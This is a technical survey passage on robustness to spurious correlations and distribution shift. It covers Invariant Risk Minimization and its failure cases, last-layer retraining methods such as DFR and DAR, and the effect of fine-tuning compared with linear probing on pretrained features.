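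Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regression problem. The core feature x₁ has variance σ². The label is y = x₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ². The spurious feature, x₂ = y + noise of variance 1, is an effect of the label. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least squares gives the following weights.

| Features used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
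|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on x₁ has the same weight in both environments. The spurious feature fails this invariance test, although the differences are small.

Ordinary training (ERM) on the pooled data gives x₁ a weight of 1/16 and x₂ a weight of 15/16. The mean squared error is then below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses x₁ alone. But if x₂ becomes −y plus noise in a test environment with σ² = 10, the pooled rule's error rises to 74, while the x₁ rule's stays at 10. Minimising the worst training error would not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, and minimising any such average here gives a rule that relies mainly on x₂.

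### The IRM objective and its practical version

IRM divides the model into a representation φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the expected loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

on the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower loss than w. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this condition means that the average label for a given value of φ(x) is the same in all training environments where that value occurs.

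The condition contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it impractical to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed IRMv1, which replaces the classifier with multiplication by a number w and fixes w at 1:

minimise Σ [ R_e(φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over φ.

The slope shows whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the loss in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

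In the regression example, with half the squared error as the loss, the pooled rule's slope is 0.29 in the environment with σ² = 10 and −0.29 in the one with σ² = 20. Smaller predictions would suit the first environment and larger ones the second. For a general linear rule a x₁ + b x₂, with s = a + b, the slope is

σ²[s(s − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

This can be zero for two different values of σ² only if b = 0 and s is 0 or 1. Two environments therefore exclude every linear rule except x₁ and the rule that always predicts zero, and x₁ has the lower loss. However, x₁ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled rule only if the penalty weight λ is large, above about 82.

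### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also used IRMv1 to train a neural network on a task called Colored MNIST. The network had to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random. Each digit was red or green, and its colour agreed with the label for 80% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
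|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No model that ignores colour can exceed 75% on average, so IRMv1 came fairly close to the best possible result. A non-linear network can therefore benefit from the method. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 by test accuracy and those for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the task with 100 random settings and squared-error loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the test data. But the network chosen by its training objective, as one must choose when the test environment is unknown, had a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

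### How many environments a linear model needs

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that the label is a linear function of hidden core features plus independent noise, and that the d observed inputs are linear mixtures of core and spurious features. Let φ be a linear representation of rank r, so it retains r independent directions. If φ passes the test in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments, it passes in every environment. With d = 100 and r = 10, this requires more than 100 environments. The theorem does not establish that minimising the objective produces a high-rank representation, and it does not cover cases with fewer environments.

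Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered the second question for classification. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The core features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_c, which is the same in every environment. The k spurious features are also normal, but their mean yμ_e and variance can both depend on the environment e. The input is a function of all these features, and each feature can be recovered from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each of E environments, to separate the effect of the objective from that of sample size.

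Their linear theorem has two parts, both for inputs that are linear functions of the features:

- If E > k, and the environments meet mild conditions that exclude coincidences among their means and variances, every linear representation that passes the test with a non-zero classifier uses only core features. The classifier is then optimal in all environments.
- If E ≤ k and the environments' means are linearly independent, some linear representation passes the test while using k + 1 − E dimensions of the spurious features. It also has a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses only core features.

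In the second case, solving the IRM problem exactly gives the wrong answer. The proof combines spurious features so that their differences between environments cancel. Take a core feature with mean y and two spurious features b₁ and b₂, all with noise of variance 1 (illustrative numbers, not from the paper). The best weight for a single feature is twice its mean for y = +1, divided by its variance.

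| Environment | Mean of b₁ for y = +1 | Mean of b₂ for y = +1 | Best weight for b₁ alone | Best weight for b₂ alone | Best weight for b₁ + b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With training environments A and B, the spurious features b₁ and b₂ each fail the test, but their sum passes. Adding the sum to the core feature raises training accuracy from 84% to 99%, so IRM will include the sum. If the spurious means of environment A change sign at test time, accuracy drops to 7%. With environment C as a third training environment, the sum and every other linear combination of b₁ and b₂ fail the test.

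Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that when E ≤ k, a predictor based only on spurious features can pass the test and outperform one based on the core features. This happens if the combined spurious signal is stronger than the core signal and the classes are not too unbalanced. In the example, a predictor that uses only the sum b₁ + b₂ is 98% accurate.

In a simulation with three core and six spurious features, the core features alone allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the spurious features 99.8%. With up to six training environments, IRM usually matched ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed. With more than six environments, IRM came close to the best core-only predictor. Even in this small linear problem, training often collapsed to the ERM solution without careful tuning of λ and the step size.

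Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so it meets the threshold, although its binary colours do not fit the model's assumption of normally distributed features. Photographs usually contain far more spurious features than a benchmark has training environments.

### A non-linear representation that depends on the region

In the linear case, each additional environment rules out some of the representations that could satisfy the invariance condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails when φ can be any function. Their theorem applies to the penalised form of the objective, which allows small violations of the condition.

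They construct φ as follows, assuming the spurious features have variance 1. In each training environment, the spurious features of each class form a cloud around the class mean. With k spurious features, nearly all points in the cloud lie at a distance of about √k from the mean. They draw a ball of radius √(εk) around each mean, with ε slightly above 1, so that the balls contain almost all the training data. If an example's spurious features lie inside a ball, φ outputs the core features and replaces the spurious ones with zeros. Otherwise, φ outputs both the core and the spurious features. The classifier on top of φ has the weights that ERM would choose for all the features.

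The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−k · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With ε = 1.5, this bound is 0.73 for 10 spurious features, 0.04 for 100 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 1,000. The theorem makes four claims about the resulting predictor:

- The invariance penalty is of order p² times a factor that grows with k and with the squared size of the environments' means, so it is tiny when k is large.
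- On at least a share 1 − p of the training data, the predictor is identical to the best core-only predictor. On the rest, it is identical to ERM.
- Suppose the mean of a new environment is at least (√ε + δ)√k away from every training class mean. The predictor is then identical to ERM on at least a share 1 − q of the new data, where q = 2E exp(−δ²)/(√π δ).
- Suppose also that the new mean is a sufficiently large negative combination of the training means, and that the ERM weights suit every training environment reasonably well. The predictor's error rate then exceeds 97.5% minus q.

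A linear representation cannot behave like this, because it applies the same matrix to every input. If it removes a spurious direction from the training data, it removes that direction everywhere. A non-linear representation can remove the direction in one region and keep it in another, much as the extra neuron in Dong and Ma's argument changes a network's output only near one test input. Each additional environment adds only two balls, so more environments help only if the balls cover the regions where test data will fall. In that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues argue, ERM should do just as well.

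The distance condition is stricter than necessary because, when bounding the chance that a new example falls inside a ball, the proof uses a variance of k along each direction for the new data, although the actual variance is 1. A direct estimate suggests that smaller shifts are enough. With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, moving each feature's mean one standard deviation away from all the training means puts almost every new example outside the balls.

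The condition excludes the important case of a test environment that exactly reverses the correlations of a training environment. Its positive examples fall where the negative examples used to be, inside a ball, so φ drops the spurious features and the predictor works well. In the informal version of the theorem, reversed correlations bring accuracy close to zero, but this is true only if the reversed means are also far from the training means.

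Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets φ memorise the training environments. The training environments may overlap freely with one another, so the relevant overlap is between training and test data. In high dimensions, modest changes in many features are enough to eliminate that overlap.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that such a representation exists, not that SGD finds it. The feature contamination theorem, by contrast, follows the network's weights during training. To reproduce the construction, a network would have to learn a sharp boundary around each cloud of training data. The theorem also does not prove that this predictor scores better on the objective than the core-only one. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it often will, because ERM has a lower loss on the few examples outside the balls.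 The linear theorem is stronger in this respect because it identifies the minimum of the objective, although an optimiser may not reach it.

Several alternatives to IRM also fail under the same construction. For example, Krueger and colleagues proposed penalising the variance of the loss across environments. Since the constructed predictor differs from the core-only one on a fraction p of the training data, the variance of its error rate is at most p²/4.

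### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can accept predictors that the original IRM condition rejects. Their objection does not depend on the number of environments or on how φ behaves away from the training data.

Their example simplifies Colored MNIST to two bits. The core bit x₁ equals the label with probability 0.9 in every environment. The spurious bit x₂ differs from the label with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. IRM gives the predictor 0.8x₁, but IRMv1 with a very large λ gives a different predictor.

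| Input | Average label when β = 0.2 | Average label when β = 0.25 | IRMv1 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.956 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.294 |

For x₁ = −1, all the values have the opposite sign. The average label for a given prediction differs between the environments, so the predictor violates the IRM condition. Its IRMv1 penalty is still zero. The slope for squared error is the average of (prediction − label) × prediction. The predictions are too large when the bits agree and too small when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the average in both environments.

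When x₂ disagrees with the label 90% of the time at test, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. More training environments would not help as long as β is below 0.28 in all of them. Increasing the penalty weight λ makes the error larger because it increases reliance on x₂. All three predictors still have the same sign as x₁, so each classifies correctly 90% of the time, and the failure affects only the size of the predictions.

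The problem occurs in this family of examples when the core bit is wrong less than about 15% of the time, so it does not occur in the original Colored MNIST, where the rate is 25%. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the new probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, but IRMv1 did worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-bit model.

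A richer class of classifiers would solve this problem, because a non-linear w could correct the two predictions separately, which would reveal that the best correction differs between environments. But it would not solve the linear problem that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. In the example with b₁ + b₂, the probability of each label given the representation is exactly the same in both training environments, so no classifier could reveal a difference.

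Kamath and colleagues also found that the exact constraints are sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. With three training environments, changing the probabilities by at most 0.005, roughly as sampling error might, left the zero predictor as the only solution with all slopes equal to zero. IRMv1 was robust to this noise at moderate λ, but its solution collapsed to the zero predictor at large λ.

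Kamath and colleagues also proved a positive result that covers non-linear representations. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the probabilities in each environment are an analytic function of some parameters, meaning one given by a power series around every point. Then for almost any choice of two or more training environments, a predictor that satisfies the full IRM condition in those environments also satisfies it in the whole family. This is because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a grouping that is not invariant would satisfy the condition in two environments only by coincidence. With continuous inputs there are infinitely many representations, so one can choose a combination of spurious features to fit the training environments, as in the example with b₁ + b₂. For infinite input spaces, their result requires a continuous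 range of training environments.

### Networks that fit every training label

If a network classifies every training example correctly, the sign of its output determines the label in all training environments. The average label for a given output is then the same in all of them, either +1 or −1, so the network satisfies the IRM condition whatever features it uses.

With the logistic loss, the IRMv1 penalty also nearly vanishes when the network fits every training example with a large margin. If every margin equals 10, the derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's scale has a magnitude of about 0.0005, and the penalty is the square of that. In Colored MNIST, random label noise prevents such a fit unless the network memorises the noisy labels.

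For the same reason, the IRM condition cannot detect feature contamination in Zhang and colleagues' task. The contaminated two-neuron network gives the right sign for every background strength between 0 and 1. Even if the training environments differed in average background strength within this range, the label would depend on the output's sign in the same way in all of them. The network would satisfy the condition but still lose its output when the background became negative.

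In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues discuss problems in which some predictor makes no errors in any environment. They suggest that ERM can find an invariant predictor in such problems, but only with data from many environments.

### Later variants and guarantees

Many later methods change how IRM searches for an invariant predictor. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) treats training as a game in which each environment has its own classifier. Its main theorem states that the game's equilibria are the same as the invariant predictors, even when the classifiers and representations are non-linear. This supports the training procedure but does not show whether a predictor that is invariant in training will stay invariant at test.

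*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a variant called MRI and compares it with IRMv1 on synthetic tasks and two versions of Colored MNIST. With one optimisation method, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on all the classification tasks, both in training and at test. A model that always gives both classes a probability of 50% has this same loss, the natural logarithm of 2, so IRMv1 had evidently collapsed. With another optimisation method, its loss on the second version of Colored MNIST was 0.17 in training and 0.47 at test. A model without access to the spurious information had losses of 0.22 and 0.24, so IRMv1 must have used colour to reach its lower training loss. MRI had losses of 0.25 and 0.29.

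In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues combined IRM with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the input a representation retains. This should make the model less likely to keep unnecessary spurious features. The bottleneck would probably not exclude the construction with the balls, because that representation already discards the spurious features for nearly all training examples.

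Other work seeks guarantees for non-linear models by making assumptions about the data. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original theorem requires φ and w to be linear, then takes a causal approach. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) gives a robustness guarantee for data from elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution. Its simulations suggest that this assumption could be relaxed.

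*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the loss in a test environment by

worst training loss + L × (distance from the test environment to the training environments),

where L is a constant that depends on the classifier. A further term for sampling error vanishes as the amount of data grows, but the distance term remains. This agrees with the conclusion of Rosenfeld and colleagues that training environments support predictions only about environments near them.

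IRM also requires someone to divide the data into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN that learns the division together with the invariant features. ZIN needs additional information about each example.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

On standard image benchmarks, IRM has generally not outperformed ERM. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods under the same conditions in a test suite called DomainBed. According to Kamath and colleagues, the comparison found that ERM achieves state-of-the-art performance with current models and data augmentation. They add that the choice of λ is often critical for IRM and that there is no known principled way to choose it.

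*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints older accuracy figures for ERM and IRM. On PACS, ERM reached 85.5% and IRM 83.5%. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, ERM reached 77.5% and IRM 78.5%.

The gaps are larger in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). The model is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one. The accuracies below are averages over the test domains.

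| Dataset | Training environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four image styles) | 3 | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 3 | 66.6% | 58.2% |
| TerraIncognita (animals at four camera sites) | 3 | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| DomainNet (six image styles) | 5 | 41.6% | 30.6% |

On PACS, the two methods were almost equal when the test images were photographs (95.9% and 95.8%), but IRM was 6 points behind on sketches.

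*Moment Alignment* (2025) also cites eight follow-up papers for the claim that IRM and its variants do not improve on ERM unless the test domains are similar enough to the training domains. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) notes that failure cases have cast doubt on the assumption behind invariance methods.

These benchmarks have three to five training environments and many possible spurious features, so the linear theorem gives no reason to expect IRM to beat ERM on them. It does not explain why IRM is 8 to 11 points worse on three of them. The penalty may make the network harder to train, as it did in Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulations. IRM trains the representation and the classifier together, so these accuracies do not show whether the network failed to learn the core features or learned them but gave them too little weight.

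## Robustness methods that work on learned features

A network that does badly under distribution shift may never have learned the core features, or it may have learned them and given them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by replacing only the last layer of a trained network. That layer is a linear classifier on the outputs of the final hidden layer, so linear theory applies to it even though those outputs are non-linear functions of the image.

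### Core features in networks that rely on the background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
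|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background recognised birds well when the background was removed. These networks started from ImageNet weights, though, so their ability to recognise birds may have come from pre-training.

A second experiment used networks trained from scratch. Each image had a simple handwritten digit above a harder picture: another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. The harder picture always determined the label. When the simple digit agreed with the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A logistic regression on their final features, fitted to balanced data, could still identify the harder digits and the clothing accurately, but not the cars and trucks. When the simple digit agreed with the label 95%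 or 99% of the time, the regression came close to the best possible accuracy on all three tasks.

Shah and colleagues studied the case of perfect agreement and examined only the networks' predictions. A network can represent a complex feature without using it in its predictions.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is a repair method based on this observation. It trains a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small reweighting set in which every group has the same size. A group is a combination of label and spurious attribute, such as water birds on land.

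Kirichenko and colleagues built this set from validation data. They kept every example from the smallest group, sampled the same number from each other group, and averaged the weights learned from ten such samples. They also penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets the weights of many features to exactly zero. The strength of this penalty is the method's only setting.

Balancing the groups makes the spurious attribute independent of the label. In the least-squares example with two features, the same change removed the spurious feature's weight but lowered ID accuracy. The mean accuracies in the table, which weight each group by its share of the training data, show that DFR also lowers ID accuracy.

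| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | DFR, worst group | Ordinary training, mean | DFR, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results were competitive with the best available in 2022. Group DRO, which minimises a softened version of the worst group's loss, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs group labels for the whole training set. Just Train Twice, which uses group labels only to choose settings, reached 86.7% and 81.1%.

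DFR was less effective at reducing ImageNet networks' preference for texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on stylised images, which lack the original texture, raised this to 34.0%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on stylised images gave 81.4%, so the existing features supported only part of the possible change.

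### Retraining with fewer group labels

Minority examples can be scarce. In the Waterbirds training set, the two minority groups have 184 and 56 of the 4,795 images, and blond men make up 1% of CelebA. Reusing the training data for the new layer would avoid the need for extra examples, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data work much better. This is probably because the network has already fitted the minority examples in its training set, so their features look more reliable than those of new examples.

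Later work reduced the need for group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that retraining can work without them, and that balancing the classes alone sometimes produces a significant gain. The longer version, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, still uses group labels for model selection, along with a handful of class labels.

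It is less clear why retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out set is an imbalanced part of the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* tested whether held-out data help by counteracting neural collapse, in which a network's representations of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. The experiments did not support this explanation.

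### When new output weights can remove a background feature

Suppose the final hidden layer outputs φ₁, …, φₘ and the new last layer computes v₁φ₁ + … + vₘφₘ. If some neurons respond only to core features and the others only to the background, setting vᵢ to zero for each background neuron makes the output independent of the background. The separate subnetworks in the XOR simulations would allow this.

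Now suppose that the layer contains only the contaminated pair from the two-neuron example, ReLU(c + b) and ReLU(b − c), where c is the core component and b the background. Take a positive c. When b is greater than c, both neurons are active and the output is

(v₁ − v₂)c + (v₁ + v₂)b.

When both neurons are active, the output is independent of the background b only if v₂ = −v₁. When b lies between −c and c, only the first neuron is active, and the output v₁(c + b) is independent of b only if v₁ = 0. Both weights must therefore be zero, so no useful last layer is independent of the background everywhere. With identity activations, the weights 1 and −1 would remove the background.

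A more flexible classifier would not help where b is below −|c|, because both neurons output zero there and the representation contains no information about c.

Mixed neurons are not always fatal. If the layer also contains ReLU(−c − b) and ReLU(c − b), then

[ReLU(c + b) − ReLU(−c − b)] + [ReLU(c − b) − ReLU(b − c)] = 2c

for every b. The two extra neurons have negative background weights, however, and feature contamination produces positive ones. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues tracks only a fraction of the neurons, so the rest of a large network might supply the missing kind.

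DFR corrects a correlation between the background and the label by balancing the groups in its reweighting set. Feature contamination involves no such correlation, so balancing the groups changes nothing. Retraining the output weights on shifted examples would not fix the contaminated pair either. If c is ±0.6 and b is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, least squares gives output weights of 1.04 and −1.04, almost the same as the original 1 and −1, and the output is still zero for 20% of the examples.

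Waterbirds seems to be a favourable case for DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores on its images are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Changing the background therefore shifts the scores by about the same amount for every bird, as in a linear model.

### Where features mix in convolutional networks

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that DFR often has to work with features that already combine core and spurious information. They measured this by replacing one part of an image with the same part of another image and recording how much the output changed. If E_core and E_spu are the changes from replacing the core and the spurious part, the core effect is the average of

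E_core / (E_core + E_spu).

A value near 100% means that the output depends almost entirely on the core part.

One experiment used images with a handwritten digit above a photograph from one of ten classes, where the digit was the spurious part. In a network trained on these images, most of the 512 features in the final layer had core effects of around 50%.

The mixing arose late in the network. The last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each recording one filter's response at different positions in the image. At a single position, the core effect was often close to 0% or 100%. Global average pooling then averages each map over all positions, which combines the responses to the digit with those to the photograph.

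Chew and Wang's Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces this average with an attention module that computes a weight for each position from the image. It keeps the convolutional layers fixed and trains the new module and last layer on 1,000 balanced images.

| Model | Core effect of the final output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
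| DFR with the last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training on data with an uninformative digit | 95.6% |

Training the attention module to predict the digit instead reduced the core effect to 6.1%. The fixed feature maps therefore contained enough information for either task, and the choice of positions determined which part of that information the output used.

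This mixing differs from the mixing in the contaminated pair because averaging is a linear operation. Suppose pooling produces the features u + s and u + 2s, where u comes from the photograph and s from the digit. Both features are mixed, but twice the first minus the second equals u. A linear classifier may therefore still be able to separate the two parts when each feature has a core effect of 50%.

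DFR may fall short partly because it has too little data to find such cancellations. It has to fit 512 weights for each of ten classes using 1,000 images. Its penalty also discourages the large opposing weights that cancellation requires. Retraining the last layer on a much larger balanced set would show how much of the shortfall comes from pooling.

DAR also improved accuracy on minority examples, but by less than one might expect from the core effects. The networks in the next table were ResNet-18s trained from random weights.

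| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits above photographs | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (generated images of dogs) | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo Animals (four classes) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars (several spurious cues) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

These figures are averages over minority examples, so they are not comparable with the worst-group accuracies of Kirichenko and colleagues. On the first dataset, DAR depended on the digit about as little as a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative, yet it misclassified 21% of the minority examples. Most of these errors probably come from difficulty in recognising the photographs.

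Attention can separate features only if they occupy different positions. On Colored MNIST, where the spurious colour covers the digit, DAR was no better than DFR. This case is closer to the contaminated pair, since a neuron at any position receives both colour and shape. Measuring the core effect of single positions on Colored MNIST would show whether the neurons combine the two.

### Fine-tuning and linear probing

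DFR relies on a network having learned good features from the task's data. A large pre-trained model may already have good features before it is trained on the task. Linear probing keeps these features fixed and trains only the last layer, or head, whereas fine-tuning trains all the layers together and can change the features.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this choice for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B holds k pre-trained features and v is the head. They assumed that the training inputs cover only some directions of the input space.

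Suppose the correct function is x₁ + x₂, and the model multiplies a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, by an output weight v. After pre-training, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the correct function. All the training inputs are (1, 0), with label 1. Linear probing, which trains only v, finds v = 1, and the model is then correct on every input.

During fine-tuning, the model's output on the training input is vb₁, so b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. If the head starts at zero, v and b₁ grow together. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, which gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. At the test input (0, 1), the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1. Training has stretched the feature only in the direction of the data, so the head that fits there is too small for other directions. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

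Their main theorem bounds the OOD error from below at every moment of fine-tuning. If the pre-trained features are perfect, the bound is

√L_OOD ≥ √σ × (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)².

Here σ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and w* is the vector of correct weights. The angle θ is the largest angle between the space of pre-trained features and the directions missing from the training data. The quantity φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²| measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the correct head v*. A random or zero head usually makes φ large, and stopping training early does not avoid the error.

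If the pre-trained features have an error of ε, the theorem subtracts ε from the last three factors before multiplying by √σ. Worse features weaken the guarantee that fine-tuning fails, because the error in the features and the error from fine-tuning can cancel. If b₂ starts at 1.27 in the example, linear probing predicts 1.27 at (0, 1), and fine-tuning from a zero head happens to predict exactly 1.

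Kumar and colleagues also prove that the ratio of linear probing's OOD loss to fine-tuning's tends to zero as the pre-trained features approach perfection. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower loss if the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the data.

"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proposes training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, fine-tuning then starts at v = 1, where the training loss is already zero, so it changes nothing. The paper proves that this method keeps the OOD error at zero when the pretrained features are perfect, but it has no such bound for imperfect features.

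### Results on deep networks

Kumar and colleagues then compared the three methods on pre-trained ResNet-50s and a CLIP vision transformer.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (six datasets) | Average OOD accuracy (ten test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Most of the OOD difference between probing and fine-tuning came from three test sets. Probing led by 24 points on DomainNet and by about 18 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Its lead averaged about one point across the other seven. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also 5 points worse on ID data, so distortion outside the training distribution cannot fully explain the gap there.

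The exceptions, where fine-tuning beat probing, fit the theory. They occurred on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets designed to resemble the training data closely, and when the pre-trained features were worse. On a task with 17 animal categories, probing had higher OOD accuracy than fine-tuning (82% against 78%), but with an older pre-trained model it had lower accuracy (66% against 71%). Fine-tuning still averaged less than probing (61.3% against 67.1%) when its stopping time and step size were chosen by OOD accuracy.

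Direct measurements of the features give weaker support for the theory. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the representations of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a smaller change for OOD images, but the difference was only 11%, whereas in the linear model the features do not change at all in directions missing from the data. Probing first had a much clearer effect, making both changes more than 15 times smaller.

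### Why the linear theory carried over

Both main steps of the proof still work with ReLU neurons. In the first layer of a fully connected network, every update to a neuron's weights is a linear combination of training inputs. The ReLU gates change the coefficients, but the weights still cannot move in a direction orthogonal to all the training inputs.

The coupling between head and features also holds in ReLU networks. For a neuron with output a ReLU(w·x), multiplying a by a positive constant has the same effect as multiplying w by it. Gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay therefore keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant, so if the head weight a grows in magnitude during training, the feature weights w must grow too.

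In feature contamination, non-linearity creates an update that is zero in a linear network. Feature distortion, by contrast, already occurs in a linear network, so Kumar and colleagues only had to identify a mechanism that deeper networks share. Their theory still does not fully explain deeper networks. ImageNet's photographs probably leave few directions of pixel space entirely uncovered, so the missing directions must lie in the internal representations, where the proof does not apply. Kumar and colleagues left non-linear activation functions and an extension to the NTK regime to future work.

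The small example shows what linearising the network around its starting weights would miss.

| Starting head v | Final b₁ | Prediction at (0, 1) after fine-tuning | Prediction of the linearised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 (from probing) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.80 |

If the head starts at zero, small changes in the features do not affect the output, so the linearised model trains only the head and matches linear probing exactly. The distortion arises entirely because the features change during training. A linear network can therefore approximate fine-tuning better than an NTK model, even though the NTK model keeps the non-linear activation function.

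### Projecting onto a core subspace

Keeping the features fixed prevents distortion but also preserves any background information they contain. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting training to the subspace of core features. In their model, this would only require replacing the input x with Px in each weight update, where P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the core directions. Px has no background component, so the background weights never grow beyond their small starting values.

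In *Don't forget the nullspace!* (2023), Idnani, Madan and colleagues observed that data from a new domain can fall partly into the nullspace of the features learned in training. A layer's nullspace consists of the vectors that its weights map to zero, so the network cannot respond to the part of the data that lies there. Idnani and colleagues projected the network's intermediate representations onto the directions with the highest training accuracy, which consistently improved OOD performance. According to *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023), they also reduced the problem with orthogonal gradient descent, which constrains the weight updates.

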